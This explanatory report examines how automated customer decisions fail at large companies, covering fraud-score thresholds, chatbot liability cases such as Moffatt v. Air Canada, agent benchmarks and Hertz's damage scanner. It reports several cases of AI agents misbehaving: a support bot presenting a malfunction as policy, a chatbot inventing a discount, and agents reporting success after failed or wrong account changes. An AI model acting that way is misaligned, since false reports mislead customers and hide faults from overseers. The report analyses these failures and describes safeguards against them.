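# How large companies fail when they rely on AI for decisions about customers

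## How companies make automated decisions about customers, and how errors spread

An automated decision is one that software makes about a customer, either on its own or unless a person intervenes. Banks use them to stop suspicious card payments, insurers to approve or query claims, car rental firms to bill for damage, and online platforms to close accounts. Some of the software follows rules that an employee wrote years ago. Some uses machine learning, and a growing share runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The company that uses a system to make decisions about its customers is called the deployer, and the supplier that built the system is often a different firm.

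Companies automate decisions so they can handle large volumes quickly. No employee can review a card payment in the second before the till prints a receipt. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* lists better fraud detection and faster, more responsive service among the benefits for consumers. But an automated system passes on mistakes as quickly as correct decisions. Following one decision from start to finish helps show how far a mistake can spread.

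### One decision from start to finish

When a woman tries to pay a garage in a town she has never visited, her card company has to allow the payment or block it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, describes the structure that most such decisions share. The company has *data* about the customer, written x, which here includes the amount, the place, the hour and her past spending. It wants to know an outcome Y, whether the payment is fraudulent, but Y is not yet known when it has to decide. So the company trains a model on past payments for which it has both x and Y, and the model computes a *score*, ŷ = f(x), for the new one. A decision rule turns the score into an action. The simplest rule uses a *threshold* τ, where the company blocks the payment if ŷ is above τ and otherwise allows it.

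Baumann gives several reasons why scores go wrong. Recorded data can differ from the facts, important variables can be missing, and the training data can contain biases from past decisions. The woman's file may have an old address or lack the hotel booking that would explain the trip. Or fraud staff may once have flagged garages in that town too readily, and the model learned to do the same from their decisions.

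The company separately chooses what *action* to take when a score is high, and this choice matters as much to the customer as the score. It can text her to ask for confirmation, decline the payment or freeze her account. The same error takes ten seconds of her time if the company sends a text, but may make her miss a rent payment if it freezes the account.

She can see the next stages. She gets a *notice*, which may be only the word "declined" on a card terminal. She makes *contact* through an app, a chatbot or a phone line. If the software there can't settle the matter, the company has to pass her to a person with the authority to do so, which is called escalation. That person checks the automated decision in a human *review*. Sometimes the review finds a wrong block, meaning that the system refused or stopped an honest or entitled customer. *Correction* then requires releasing the payment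 and also clearing the fraud marker from her file, because a marker that stays there becomes data for the next decision.

Many customers drop out of this process. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US insurance legislators, cites figures from the health research group KFF on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public insurance that mainly covers older people. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the insurers' refusals to authorise a treatment in advance, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed just under 10% of all refusals. The figures cover all refusals, whether made by software or a doctor, and people probably appeal their strongest cases, so appeals against the other refusals would succeed less often. But even if only one in five of the refusals that nobody appealed was wrong, those errors would outnumber the ones that insurers corrected.

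### Fixed rules, machine-learning scores and language-model agents

Three kinds of software make these decisions, and they fail differently.

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote, such as "decline the card after three wrong PIN entries". Anyone with access can read it, and it always gives the same result for the same input. Most of its errors occur in cases its author did not think of.

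To build a machine-learning score, such as the fraud score in the garage example, a company fits a model to past cases instead of writing a rule. Life insurers use such models to approve and refuse applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a topic page from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. A score can pick up combinations of signs that no employee would think to write down. But staff often cannot tell why a particular customer scored high, and they can describe the model's errors only as rates across many customers. Those rates can worsen as customers or fraud methods change, which practitioners call drift.

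A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads the customer's message, chooses a next step and carries it out with tools the company has connected, such as the account database or the refund form. A customer who writes that a garage charged her twice might have her money back within a minute. But two people with the same problem can get different outcomes because they phrased it differently, and the model can describe a policy that does not exist. Fluent but false output like this is called hallucination, and 70% of the financial firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) named it among their main AI risks.

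Companies combine models, fixed rules and agents. For a single blocked payment, a model may compute the score, a fixed rule may exempt hospital bills, and an agent may answer the customer who asks what happened. The agent is then explaining a score it did not produce and may not have access to.

### How widely companies automate

Official surveys mostly count firms that use AI, a broader group than firms that let it decide a customer's case. This difference matters when reading the figures below.

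The newest British figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, though the regulators caution that changes in respondents and scope limit the comparison. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% have deployed agents. 46% of the firms have agents that act within predefined rules, 22% have agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% have agents with broad autonomy. About 16% use agents for automated customer communications, rising to 34% with planned deployments. The share is no more than 9%, including planned deployments, for executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

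Those low numbers cover only agents, and a bank can automate a great deal without them. The 2024 edition of the survey asked about all kinds of AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. Most of the models had low materiality, which can mean that they affected few customers.

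The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide about their use of AI. It found that 74% were at least piloting AI for customer support, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk. Among traditional institutions, as opposed to financial technology companies, the figure for customer support was 67%. The survey is a weak guide to the largest companies because firms volunteered for it and only 49 of them had more than 5,000 staff.

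US health insurance offers better evidence on large firms, because 16 states used their powers to examine insurers to survey them, chiefly those with more than $250 million in premiums. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises the answers of 93 insurers. The share of insurers with AI in production was 70% for fraud detection, 62% for claims adjudication and 29% for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The survey counted some ordinary statistical models as AI, which raises these figures.

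According to Humphreys's memo, 52 of the 76 companies that sell individual plans use AI to approve prior authorization requests or are looking into it, and 9 do so for denials. Insurers can fairly point to this as restraint, since software that only approves requests never refuses anyone. But it still sorts patients into those it approves and the rest, who wait for a person who knows the software did not approve them.

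Official data for the European Union are coarser because they cover any use of AI, including uses that don't involve customers. In 2024, 41.2% of enterprises with 250 or more staff used AI, compared with 13.5% of all enterprises with ten or more, according to Eurostat figures reported in Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*. The overall figure rose to about 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

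### Thresholds and base rates

Even a model that works exactly as its builders intended will block many honest people. An invented but realistic example makes the arithmetic plain.

A card company screens 10 million customers a month, of whom 20,000 are fraudulent. Its model catches 90% of these, or 18,000, and misses 2,000. It also blocks 0.5% of the 9,980,000 honest customers, or 49,900 people. The company therefore blocks 67,900 customers, 73% of whom are honest.

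The reason is the base rate, the share of fraud among all customers, which here is 0.2%. Honest customers outnumber fraudulent ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly blocking 0.5% of the honest customers affects more people than blocking 90% of the fraudulent ones. If fraud were ten times as common, 21% of the blocks made by a model with the same two rates would be wrong. A company therefore needs to know its own base rate to work out how many of its blocks will be wrong when a supplier claims that a product "catches 90% of fraud with a 0.5% error rate".

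Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. This model treats 99.5% of customers correctly, but a program that never blocked anyone would treat 99.8% correctly.

The model is still useful, since a customer it blocks is about 130 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. That is a strong reason to send the customer a text message, but not to close their account.

The company can reduce wrong blocks by raising the threshold, but then it misses more fraud. The table adds a higher and a lower threshold to the original one, on the assumption that the scores of honest and fraudulent customers form two bell curves of equal width.

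| Threshold | Fraud caught | Fraud missed | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,600 (78%) | 4,400 | 9,980 (0.1%) | 39% |
| Original | 18,000 (90%) | 2,000 | 49,900 (0.5%) | 73% |
| Low | 19,200 (96%) | 800 | 199,600 (2%) | 91% |

As the threshold is lowered, catching each additional fraudster means many more wrong blocks. Lowering it from the high threshold to the original one stops 2,400 more fraudsters, with about 17 extra wrong blocks for each. Lowering it further to the low threshold stops another 1,200, with about 125 extra wrong blocks for each.

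The best threshold depends on how much a wrong block costs, and on whether the company counts its customers' losses as well as its own. If a missed fraud costs the company $500 and a wrong block costs it $10 in phone calls and lost fees, the original threshold is the cheapest of the three, at about $1.5 million a month against $2.3 million for the high one. If the customer's losses, such as a missed train, a late fee or an hour on the phone, bring the total cost of a wrong block to $50, the high threshold becomes the cheapest, at $2.7 million against $3.5 million for the original. With the same model, a company that counts only its own costs will block more honest customers than one that also counts its customers' costs, even if nobody makes a mistake.

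### How one fault reaches many customers

If a faulty update doubles the card company's wrong-block rate from 0.5% to 1%, it adds 49,900 wrong blocks a month, or roughly 1,660 for each day the fault goes unnoticed. The change may look small on a dashboard, because overall accuracy falls only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

The extra work then falls on customer service. If half of the additional people phone and each call lasts ten minutes, the company needs about 4,200 more hours of staff time that month. That is the work of about 25 full-time employees, whom it had no reason to hire. Customers with unrelated problems wait in the same queue.

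A poor caseworker would harm far fewer people than the faulty update, because a fault in the model affects every case. If 500 caseworkers shared the 10 million customers equally, each would handle 20,000 a month, or 0.2% of them. A caseworker who doubled the usual rate of wrong blocks would harm about 100 additional people. Even one who blocked every customer on their list would wrongly block fewer than 20,000, well under half as many as the faulty update.

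People and software differ here in how their mistakes are distributed, and people don't necessarily make fewer. If each caseworker independently has a 1% chance of such a bad month, and the model has a 1% chance of such a bad update, the expected harm is the same, at 499 additional wrong blocks a month. With caseworkers, about five of the 500 have a bad month at any time, so the company sees a steady total of around 500 additional errors a month and can plan for them. With the model, it typically sees none for years and then 49,900 at once. A complaints department staffed for the average could handle the caseworkers' errors but not the surge from a bad update.

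One advantage of software is that engineers can restore the previous version of a model in an afternoon, whereas retraining hundreds of people takes months. But this helps only once somebody has noticed the fault.

A systemic failure is one fault that harms many customers at once, or that harms the same customers at many companies, which can happen when several companies rely on the same model. The fault can also be outside the model. A data feed that marks every address as newly changed will raise thousands of scores. A wrong setting at the action stage can freeze accounts when the company meant to send a text, and an error in the notice template gives all 67,900 blocked customers the wrong phone number.

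The harm can also fall unevenly. At its ordinary rate, the card company makes about 600,000 wrong blocks a year. If these were random, nearly 6% of honest customers would be wrongly blocked at least once, most of them only once. But if the model reacts to something lasting, such as a job that involves constant travel, it could produce the same total by blocking the same 49,900 people every month. The company's monthly statistics would be the same either way.

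### When use becomes dependence

A company depends on an AI system when it can no longer make, explain or correct decisions about customers without it. Running every payment through a model does not by itself make a company dependent on it.

At high volumes, caseworkers first lose the ability to decide. With 20,000 customers a month each, the 500 imaginary caseworkers would have about 30 seconds per customer, too little for a proper review. A real company that has automated will also have kept far fewer than 500. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance uses the phrase "collective forgetting" for the gradual loss of the knowledge that staff would need to run a process by hand in a crisis. In its survey, 55% of firms named this, together with the loss of human oversight, as a leading risk. The share was 60% among traditional institutions and 42% among regulators. These figures measure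 opinions about a danger, not how much skill firms have lost, but the firms' greater concern is notable because they run the processes.

How well firms can explain their decisions is harder to judge from outside. In the same survey, half of the firms used methods that estimate which inputs drove a model's output, and the other half did not or were unsure. A firm in the second group can tell a blocked customer little more than that her score was high.

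A company that bought its model may have to wait for the supplier to find and repair a fault. The October 2026 British survey suggests that this is common. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the survey's finding that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

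Dependence is a condition of the whole company, while a single point of failure is one part of its systems whose fault stops or corrupts the entire service because nothing else can do its work. A stoppage is easier to deal with because everyone notices when payments cease, as they do in a supplier outage. A corrupted score can block people for weeks while every system shows as running normally. The danger grows when several stages use the same part. For example, the same fraud score may block a payment, appear on the screen of the employee who takes the customer's call, and serve as the main evidence in the review. If the score is wrong, all three decisions are probably wrong too, even though the customer seems to have had three separate chances.

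A company depends less on an automated system if it has a fallback, meaning people, rules or a second system that can take over when the automated one is unavailable or switched off. The fallback need not be as good. Crude rules that catch half of the fraud would let 10,000 fraudulent customers through in a month instead of 2,000, which is expensive, but the company could switch off a faulty model the same day and still have some protection. If two card companies send every payment through identical models, the one that keeps its old rules tested and ready depends on its model far less than the one that deleted them.

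## Chatbots that state company policy and act on accounts

A customer loses her wallet and asks her bank, through the chat window in its app, to freeze her cards. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to test language-model agents at an imaginary bank. The bank's rules for her type of card, together with her recent transactions, require the agent to cancel the card instead of freezing it. The agent has to find the rule, check the account, choose the correct action and explain it to her.

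### How a customer-service agent works

The bank's staff first write *instructions*, a text that the software gives the language model at the start of every conversation. The instructions cover, for example, which requests to accept, how to verify the customer's identity and when to transfer her to a human agent.

The instructions are too short to hold every rule. The imaginary bank has 698 documents on fees, card types and internal procedures, and an average task requires about 19 of them. The software therefore searches the documents for passages that match the conversation and adds them to the model's input, a step called *retrieval*.

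The model can access the bank's database only through *tools*. It writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a function and a card number, and the bank's software executes the request and returns the result. Some tools only look up information, while others change the account. *CAST* (2026) describes an older test set in an online shop, where seven of the agent's 15 tools can change records. An average task at the imaginary bank takes nine or ten tool calls, and the longest takes 33.

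Finally, the model writes the reply, using its input and what it learned in training. The same process produces sentences that restate the bank's policy and sentences that only resemble what banks usually write, and the customer can't tell them apart.

### What fails at each step

If a policy document is missing, or the search doesn't find it, the model will often produce a plausible answer anyway. If the company never deleted last year's version, the agent may repeat it accurately and still mislead the customer. Better search solves only part of the problem. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each task required, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks, compared with 25.5% for the best agent that had to search. The agents had trouble combining rules from several documents and keeping up with changes to the account during the conversation.

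A support bot at Cursor, a start-up that sells an AI code editor, invented a company policy. In April 2025 Cursor's software began logging customers out when they switched between devices. Customers who complained got an email from the bot, under the name "Sam", that described the logouts as expected behaviour under a new login policy, Fortune reported. The email presented "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, according to eWeek. Customers had begun to cancel by the time co-founder Michael Truell apologised. He blamed an AI hallucination and a bug in how the software managed login sessions, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

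The bot had presented a malfunction as company policy. Customers who believe a fault is intentional have no reason to report it, so such an answer can also hide the fault from the company. Cursor's customers were programmers who discussed the problem on Reddit and Hacker News, and the mistake became public within days. An insurer's customers would probably have taken much longer to discover it.

An agent can also mishandle an account. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 14 commercially or openly available models on 507 simulated requests in retail, travel, car insurance and two companies' internal help desks. They counted an attempt as successful only if the company's records were correct at the end. On average, 80% of the failures began with a tool problem, such as a failed lookup, from which the agent did not recover. Sometimes it carried on as if the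 action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made the wrong change to a record, sometimes while reporting success.

These wrong changes deserve separate attention because the customer may leave satisfied. A company that compared only success rates would see little difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, which completed 66.5% and 65.4% of attempts. But wrong changes made up 2.0% of Claude's failures and 8.3% of GPT-5.4's. At those rates, 100,000 requests as hard as these would lead to about 670 wrong changes with Claude and 2,900 with GPT-5.4.

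The last failure is a promise the company doesn't want to keep. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, cites an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026 about a British business whose chat assistant made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The article argues that courts should apply the ordinary law of agency. Under its doctrine of apparent authority, a business is responsible for an agent's promise if the business led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. An 80% discount may be too generous to believe, but customers can more easily believe a refund deadline, which was the subject of the case that lawyers cite most often.

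### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page on the website that excluded applications after travel.

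Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38 in Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the linked page and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon but no refund.

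Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online tribunal for small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that the reliance caused a loss.

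Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He said the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also argued that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should check one part of a website against another. A third defence, based on the airline's contract terms, failed because Air Canada did not submit those terms.

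The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. With interest and tribunal fees, the total was $812.02.

The ruling is well known but narrow. Rivers found that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of its information, but he did not hold that a chatbot's promise is a contract. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, and a company that documented its testing and submitted its terms as evidence might do better. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, sees the decision as a small step beyond older cases about pre-programmed tools. National Magazine, a publication for Canadian lawyers, expected the rules on AI and company liability to come from somewhere other than a small claims court.

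The case is also weak evidence about language models. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. An employee may have written the wrong answer into a script.

### Rulings and regulators since Moffatt

A German court has since rejected a similar defence. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held the company directly liable and described the summaries as Google's own statements. The publishers were not customers who had relied on a company's account of its own rules, as Moffatt was, but neither decision made the reader responsible for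 catching the error.

In January 2026, by contrast, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China declined to hold a developer to its chatbot's promise. A user had asked the general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he objected, the chatbot suggested that he sue and promised him compensation if it was wrong. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, puts the promised amount at 100,000 yuan. Sixth Tone reports that he sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding declaration and that the developer had not authorised this one to speak for it.

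The Chinese and Canadian approaches are more similar than the outcomes suggest. Liang explains that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault, and that clear warnings and reasonable technical precautions count in its favour. Rivers also asked whether Air Canada had taken reasonable care. The cases differ more in what the chatbots were asked about. An airline can check a chatbot's answers against its own refund rules, but the developer of a general chatbot can't check every fact about every university. The Hangzhou decision therefore offers limited reassurance to a company whose chatbot misstates the company's own policy.

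A Dutch case was closer to Moffatt's. For more than two months, a customer of the online bank Bunq could not use her savings, which she blamed on wrong and incomplete advice from its chatbots. Her complaint also concerned a late response to a data request. Kifid (2026), the Dutch institute for financial complaints, partly upheld the complaint but rejected her claim for damages.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June. It says state legislatures could remove the defence that the AI was responsible, and cites California's AB 316 (2025). Regulators can also act before anyone sues. According to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025), the Dutch privacy and competition authorities told organisations to make sure their chatbots do not give evasive, misleading or incorrect information.

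### Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

An agent that handles one customer's request correctly may fail with the next customer who has the same problem, because language models generate text partly at random and people phrase things differently. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this called *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate tries. With k set to eight, it can represent the chance that an agent correctly handles all eight customers with the same problem.

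In the tau-bench test, one language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and another has to help the customer. Software then compares the company's database with the correct result. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, its chance of completing the same task eight times in a row was below 25% on average.

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. The probabilities are unknown, so researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k tries contain no failure:

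pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With five successes in six tries, there are 15 possible groups of four, and five of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%.

Agents that a supplier describes as having "90% success" on a single try can differ widely in pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half has a pass^8 of (1 + 0.8^8) / 2, or 58%. An agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 90%.

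A company should generally prefer the agent with the higher pass^8 because its failures are concentrated in certain requests, which the company can give to staff once it has identified them. The other agent may fail on any request.

Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times and found that this pattern varies widely between models. Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 66.5% on a single try and a pass^20 of 47.5%, which means that it handled nearly half of the tasks correctly every time. If its single-try success rate had applied equally to every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. Kimi-K3 was nine points behind on a single try, at 57.4%, but 30 points behind on pass^20, at 17.6%.

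Scores on the original kind of task are now high. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated the test into Japanese and added the test's newer telecom tasks. In single tries, Claude Fable 5 completed 90.7% of the airline tasks, 84.5% of the retail tasks and 99.4% of the telecom tasks. The paper also found that about 10% of the English airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because the instructions left out information the agent needed. The English test had excluded many attempts in which a model returned nothing usable. Counting these as failures lowered one small model's airline score from 93.3% to 28.7%, though the leading models' scores changed little.

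Banking remains harder. Sierra, which created tau-bench and also builds customer-service agents, added the imaginary bank and spoken conversations to the test in 2026. In March the best agent completed 25.5% of the banking tasks in one try. By the start of December the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* was 51.3%, from Qwen3.8 Max. Real requests are often simpler than these tasks, but real customers are less cooperative than simulated ones.

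AI models can be inconsistent even on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short questions, made up of 136 groups of four versions that differ only in details such as names or layout. The strictest score counts a group as correct only if the model answers each version correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score.

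| Test | Model | One try | All tries correct | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 16 |
| Easy questions (Kelly and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 16 |
| Business requests (Li and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 20 |
| Business requests (Li and colleagues) | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 20 |
| Banking requests (Shi and colleagues) | Best results, March 2026 | 25.5% | 13.4% | 4 |

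Models fail less often on ordinary questions than on the exam, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved misreading an image, which matters more for photographs of car damage than for typed questions about refunds. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the final set of basic questions correctly, so a company should compare its agent's error rate with that of its own staff, if it knows that rate.

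Two of the findings apply to customer service. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four versions of a question, it usually had trouble with only one version, so a company that tests a single wording can miss the one that fails. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. A company whose refund rule differs from the industry norm should therefore expect some answers to describe the norm.

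### Limiting the damage

The software around the model can matter as much as the model. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026) compares customer-service agents built by AI coding tools with those built by human experts. The best AI-built set completed 23.9% of the tasks and the experts' set completed 82.2%, although the experts used openly available models far more often.

One safeguard is to have the agent quote the policy it relies on, with the document's title and date. Ordinary software can then check that the quoted words appear in the current version and block the reply if they don't. Cursor's one-device rule would have failed this check because there was no document to quote. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the correct page, but Moffatt would have had to open it to discover the contradiction. A quotation would have put the airline's actual rule in the chat. The check won't catch an outdated document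 that is still on file, or a real rule that applies to a different type of card.

A company can limit a chatbot's actions by limiting what its tools allow. If the refund tool rejects amounts over $50, the limit holds whatever the chatbot writes, whereas an instruction to "never refund more than $50" depends on the chatbot complying in every conversation. The tool can also take the customer ID from the customer's login instead of from the chatbot, which prevents the chatbot from changing another customer's account. A checkout that accepts only discount codes created by staff will reject an 80% discount that a chatbot made up.

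A limit on each refund is not enough, because a faulty chatbot can issue thousands of small ones overnight. A daily limit of $10,000 on total refunds would stop it after 200 refunds of $50.

Companies have a reason to limit the refunds a chatbot can issue, because refunds cost them money. They have less reason to limit actions that mainly hurt the customer, such as cancelling a booking or closing a complaint. If a chatbot needs approval to refund $60 but not to close an account, its limits protect the company better than its customers.

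The agent should ask the customer to confirm a step that is hard to undo before taking it, as some of Li and colleagues' tasks require. The confirmation is more reliable if the software generates it from the tool request itself, showing the card's last digits, the action and whether the bank can reverse it, because a summary written by the model may be correct while the request is wrong. After the step, the software can reread the record and report success only if the change is there.

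Asking customers to confirm an action does not help when they don't know the rule. The woman with the lost wallet would confirm a freeze, even though the bank's policy requires a cancellation. Where the policy allows, the bank can freeze the cards immediately and cancel them later, since a freeze is reversible. In one of Shi and colleagues' scripts, the simulated customer waits until the agent has frozen all three of her debit cards, then mentions that she has found one in a jacket pocket.

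## Screens and messages that make a decision hard to question

Customers rarely see what a model produced about them. They see a screen or message the company built around that output, and the design affects whether they accept the decision, challenge it or give up. For example, a damage scanner finds a difference between two sets of photographs of a rental car, which may be a dent, a shadow or a smudge. When the company sends the renter a bill with a button to pay, it treats that uncertain finding as a debt.

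Several design choices can make a decision look more settled than it is. The company can write that the customer damaged the car, or that a scanner flagged a mark that nobody has checked. It can send evidence that lets the customer test the claim, or only a blurred close-up. It chooses what happens if the customer does nothing; with a bill, the customer usually owes the money. It sets deadlines for the customer and may set none for itself. It can put the dispute button beside the payment button or several pages away. It also decides at what point a dispute puts the charge on hold and requires an employee to answer.

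### Hertz's damage scanner

Years before it used AI, Hertz wanted photographs to end arguments about damage. Mark Frissora, a former chief executive, said of a plan to photograph cars in high resolution that "there will be no discussion", according to ABA Journal's *Hertz to Use Digital Scan to Assess Renters for Car Damage*. He said Hertz was losing about $170 million a year on damage it could not recover from renters.

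In autumn 2024 Hertz began using scanners from the supplier UVeye at Atlanta's airport. Cameras take thousands of pictures of each car as it leaves and returns, and software compares them. The Star's *AI is making sure you pay for that ding* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the system creates and sends the damage report automatically. An employee reviews the report only if the customer objects after getting the bill.

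A renter named Patrick got such a bill minutes after he returned a Volkswagen in Atlanta to Thrifty, a Hertz brand. The scanner had found a one-inch scuff on a rear wheel. *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage* (Ismail, 2025) reports that Hertz charged him $440: $250 for the repair, $125 for processing and $65 for administration. The web app let him compare pictures of the wheel from before and after the rental. It also offered him $52 off if he accepted the charge and paid within two days, or $32.50 off if he paid within a week.

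Patrick wanted to ask about the charge first. The chatbot could flag his claim for later review, but it could not connect him to an employee. He could have phoned Thrifty's ordinary support line, although the site didn't make this clear. Instead, he followed a "Contact Us" link and sent an email, which could take up to 10 days to be answered. Both discounts could expire before anyone replied.

Two other customers received similar bills. Kelly Rogers and her husband had already passed through airport security in Atlanta when the Hertz app notified them of a dent in a minivan's door. Adam Foley was back home in San Antonio when Hertz billed him for two small dents, according to CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages*. In both cases, fees made up more than half of the total.

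| Customer | Repair | Fees | Total | Discount for quick payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick (Ismail) | $250 | $190 | $440 | $52 within two days, $32.50 within a week |
| Kelly Rogers (The Star) | $80 | $115 | $195 | $65 within one day |
| Adam Foley (CBS News) | $160 | $190 | $350 | Not reported |

Patrick's discounts equal 80% and 50% of the administration fee, so Hertz may have been waiving part of the cost of handling a claim that nobody contested. But the discounts also mean that a renter who questions the bill risks paying more. If Patrick disputed the bill and lost, he would pay $440 instead of $388. Even ignoring the time it would take, disputing made financial sense only if he had at least a 12% chance of winning. Rogers could pay $130 instead of $195, so she needed at least a 33% chance. A renter who is certain that the car was undamaged but doubts that Hertz will listen may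 sensibly pay. Patrick refused because he did not think saving about $30 was worth accepting responsibility. AutoSlash (2025), a car rental booking site, warns that customers who take the discount will find it much harder to appeal later.

The Rogers bill also conflicted with an inspection by a Hertz employee, who had checked the minivan on its return and, according to the couple, had not flagged any damage. Hertz later reviewed the case and confirmed the dent as new. The scanner may well have been right, since companies buy scanners to find what employees miss, and UVeye advertises that its product can "detect 5X more damage than manual checks". But when the companies launched the scheme, UVeye's chief executive told Auto Rental News that the scanners would "complement manual checks". In this case, Hertz billed the customer before anyone had compared the two inspections.

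UVeye told CBS News that it calibrates the scanners to detect different levels of damage for different clients. Cyber Daily reported that Hertz's policy treats dents under one inch as regular wear. It also described a renter's complaint about a charge for a barely visible dent. The picture of the dent didn't show its size, and without a measurement, a customer can't tell whether Hertz has followed its policy.

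### Hertz's defence and the questions it faced

Hertz says the old manual inspections were "subjective and inconsistent", and that scans make customers more confident that they will not pay for somebody else's damage. A time-stamped picture of a scratch at pickup does protect the next renter better than an employee's memory. The company told CBS News that it had scanned more than 675,000 rentals and that over 97% showed no billable damage.

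The 97% figure shows that charges are uncommon, but not how many are correct. At most about 20,000 of the scanned rentals had billable damage by Hertz's count. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of undamaged cars, 97% of renters could still go uncharged, yet about a third of the charges would be wrong.

Customers also have trouble using the pictures that are supposed to protect them. When a CBS News crew rented a car from Hertz in Phoenix, nobody told them about the scanner, and they could not see the "before" images when they asked at the counter, though they received no bill. Hertz waived Foley's charges after he complained publicly on LinkedIn, and he believes the company would not have waived them without the national news coverage.

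In August 2025 two members of Congress asked Hertz for explanations. Nancy Mace (2025), the Republican chair of a House Oversight subcommittee, requested a staff briefing by 27 August, partly because federal employees rent from Hertz on official business. She wrote that Hertz was "apparently the only" US rental company that sent customers damage assessments without human review, a claim based on a New York Post report.

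Rivals described their practice differently. Sixt said on its website that it checks and verifies its scanner's photographs, Avis called its damage assessment "human-led", and Enterprise said it did not use AI for this purpose. But a check before billing does not guarantee a fair dispute process. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Sixt had sent disputed charges to a collection agency even when it had not sent the customer photos or an invoice.

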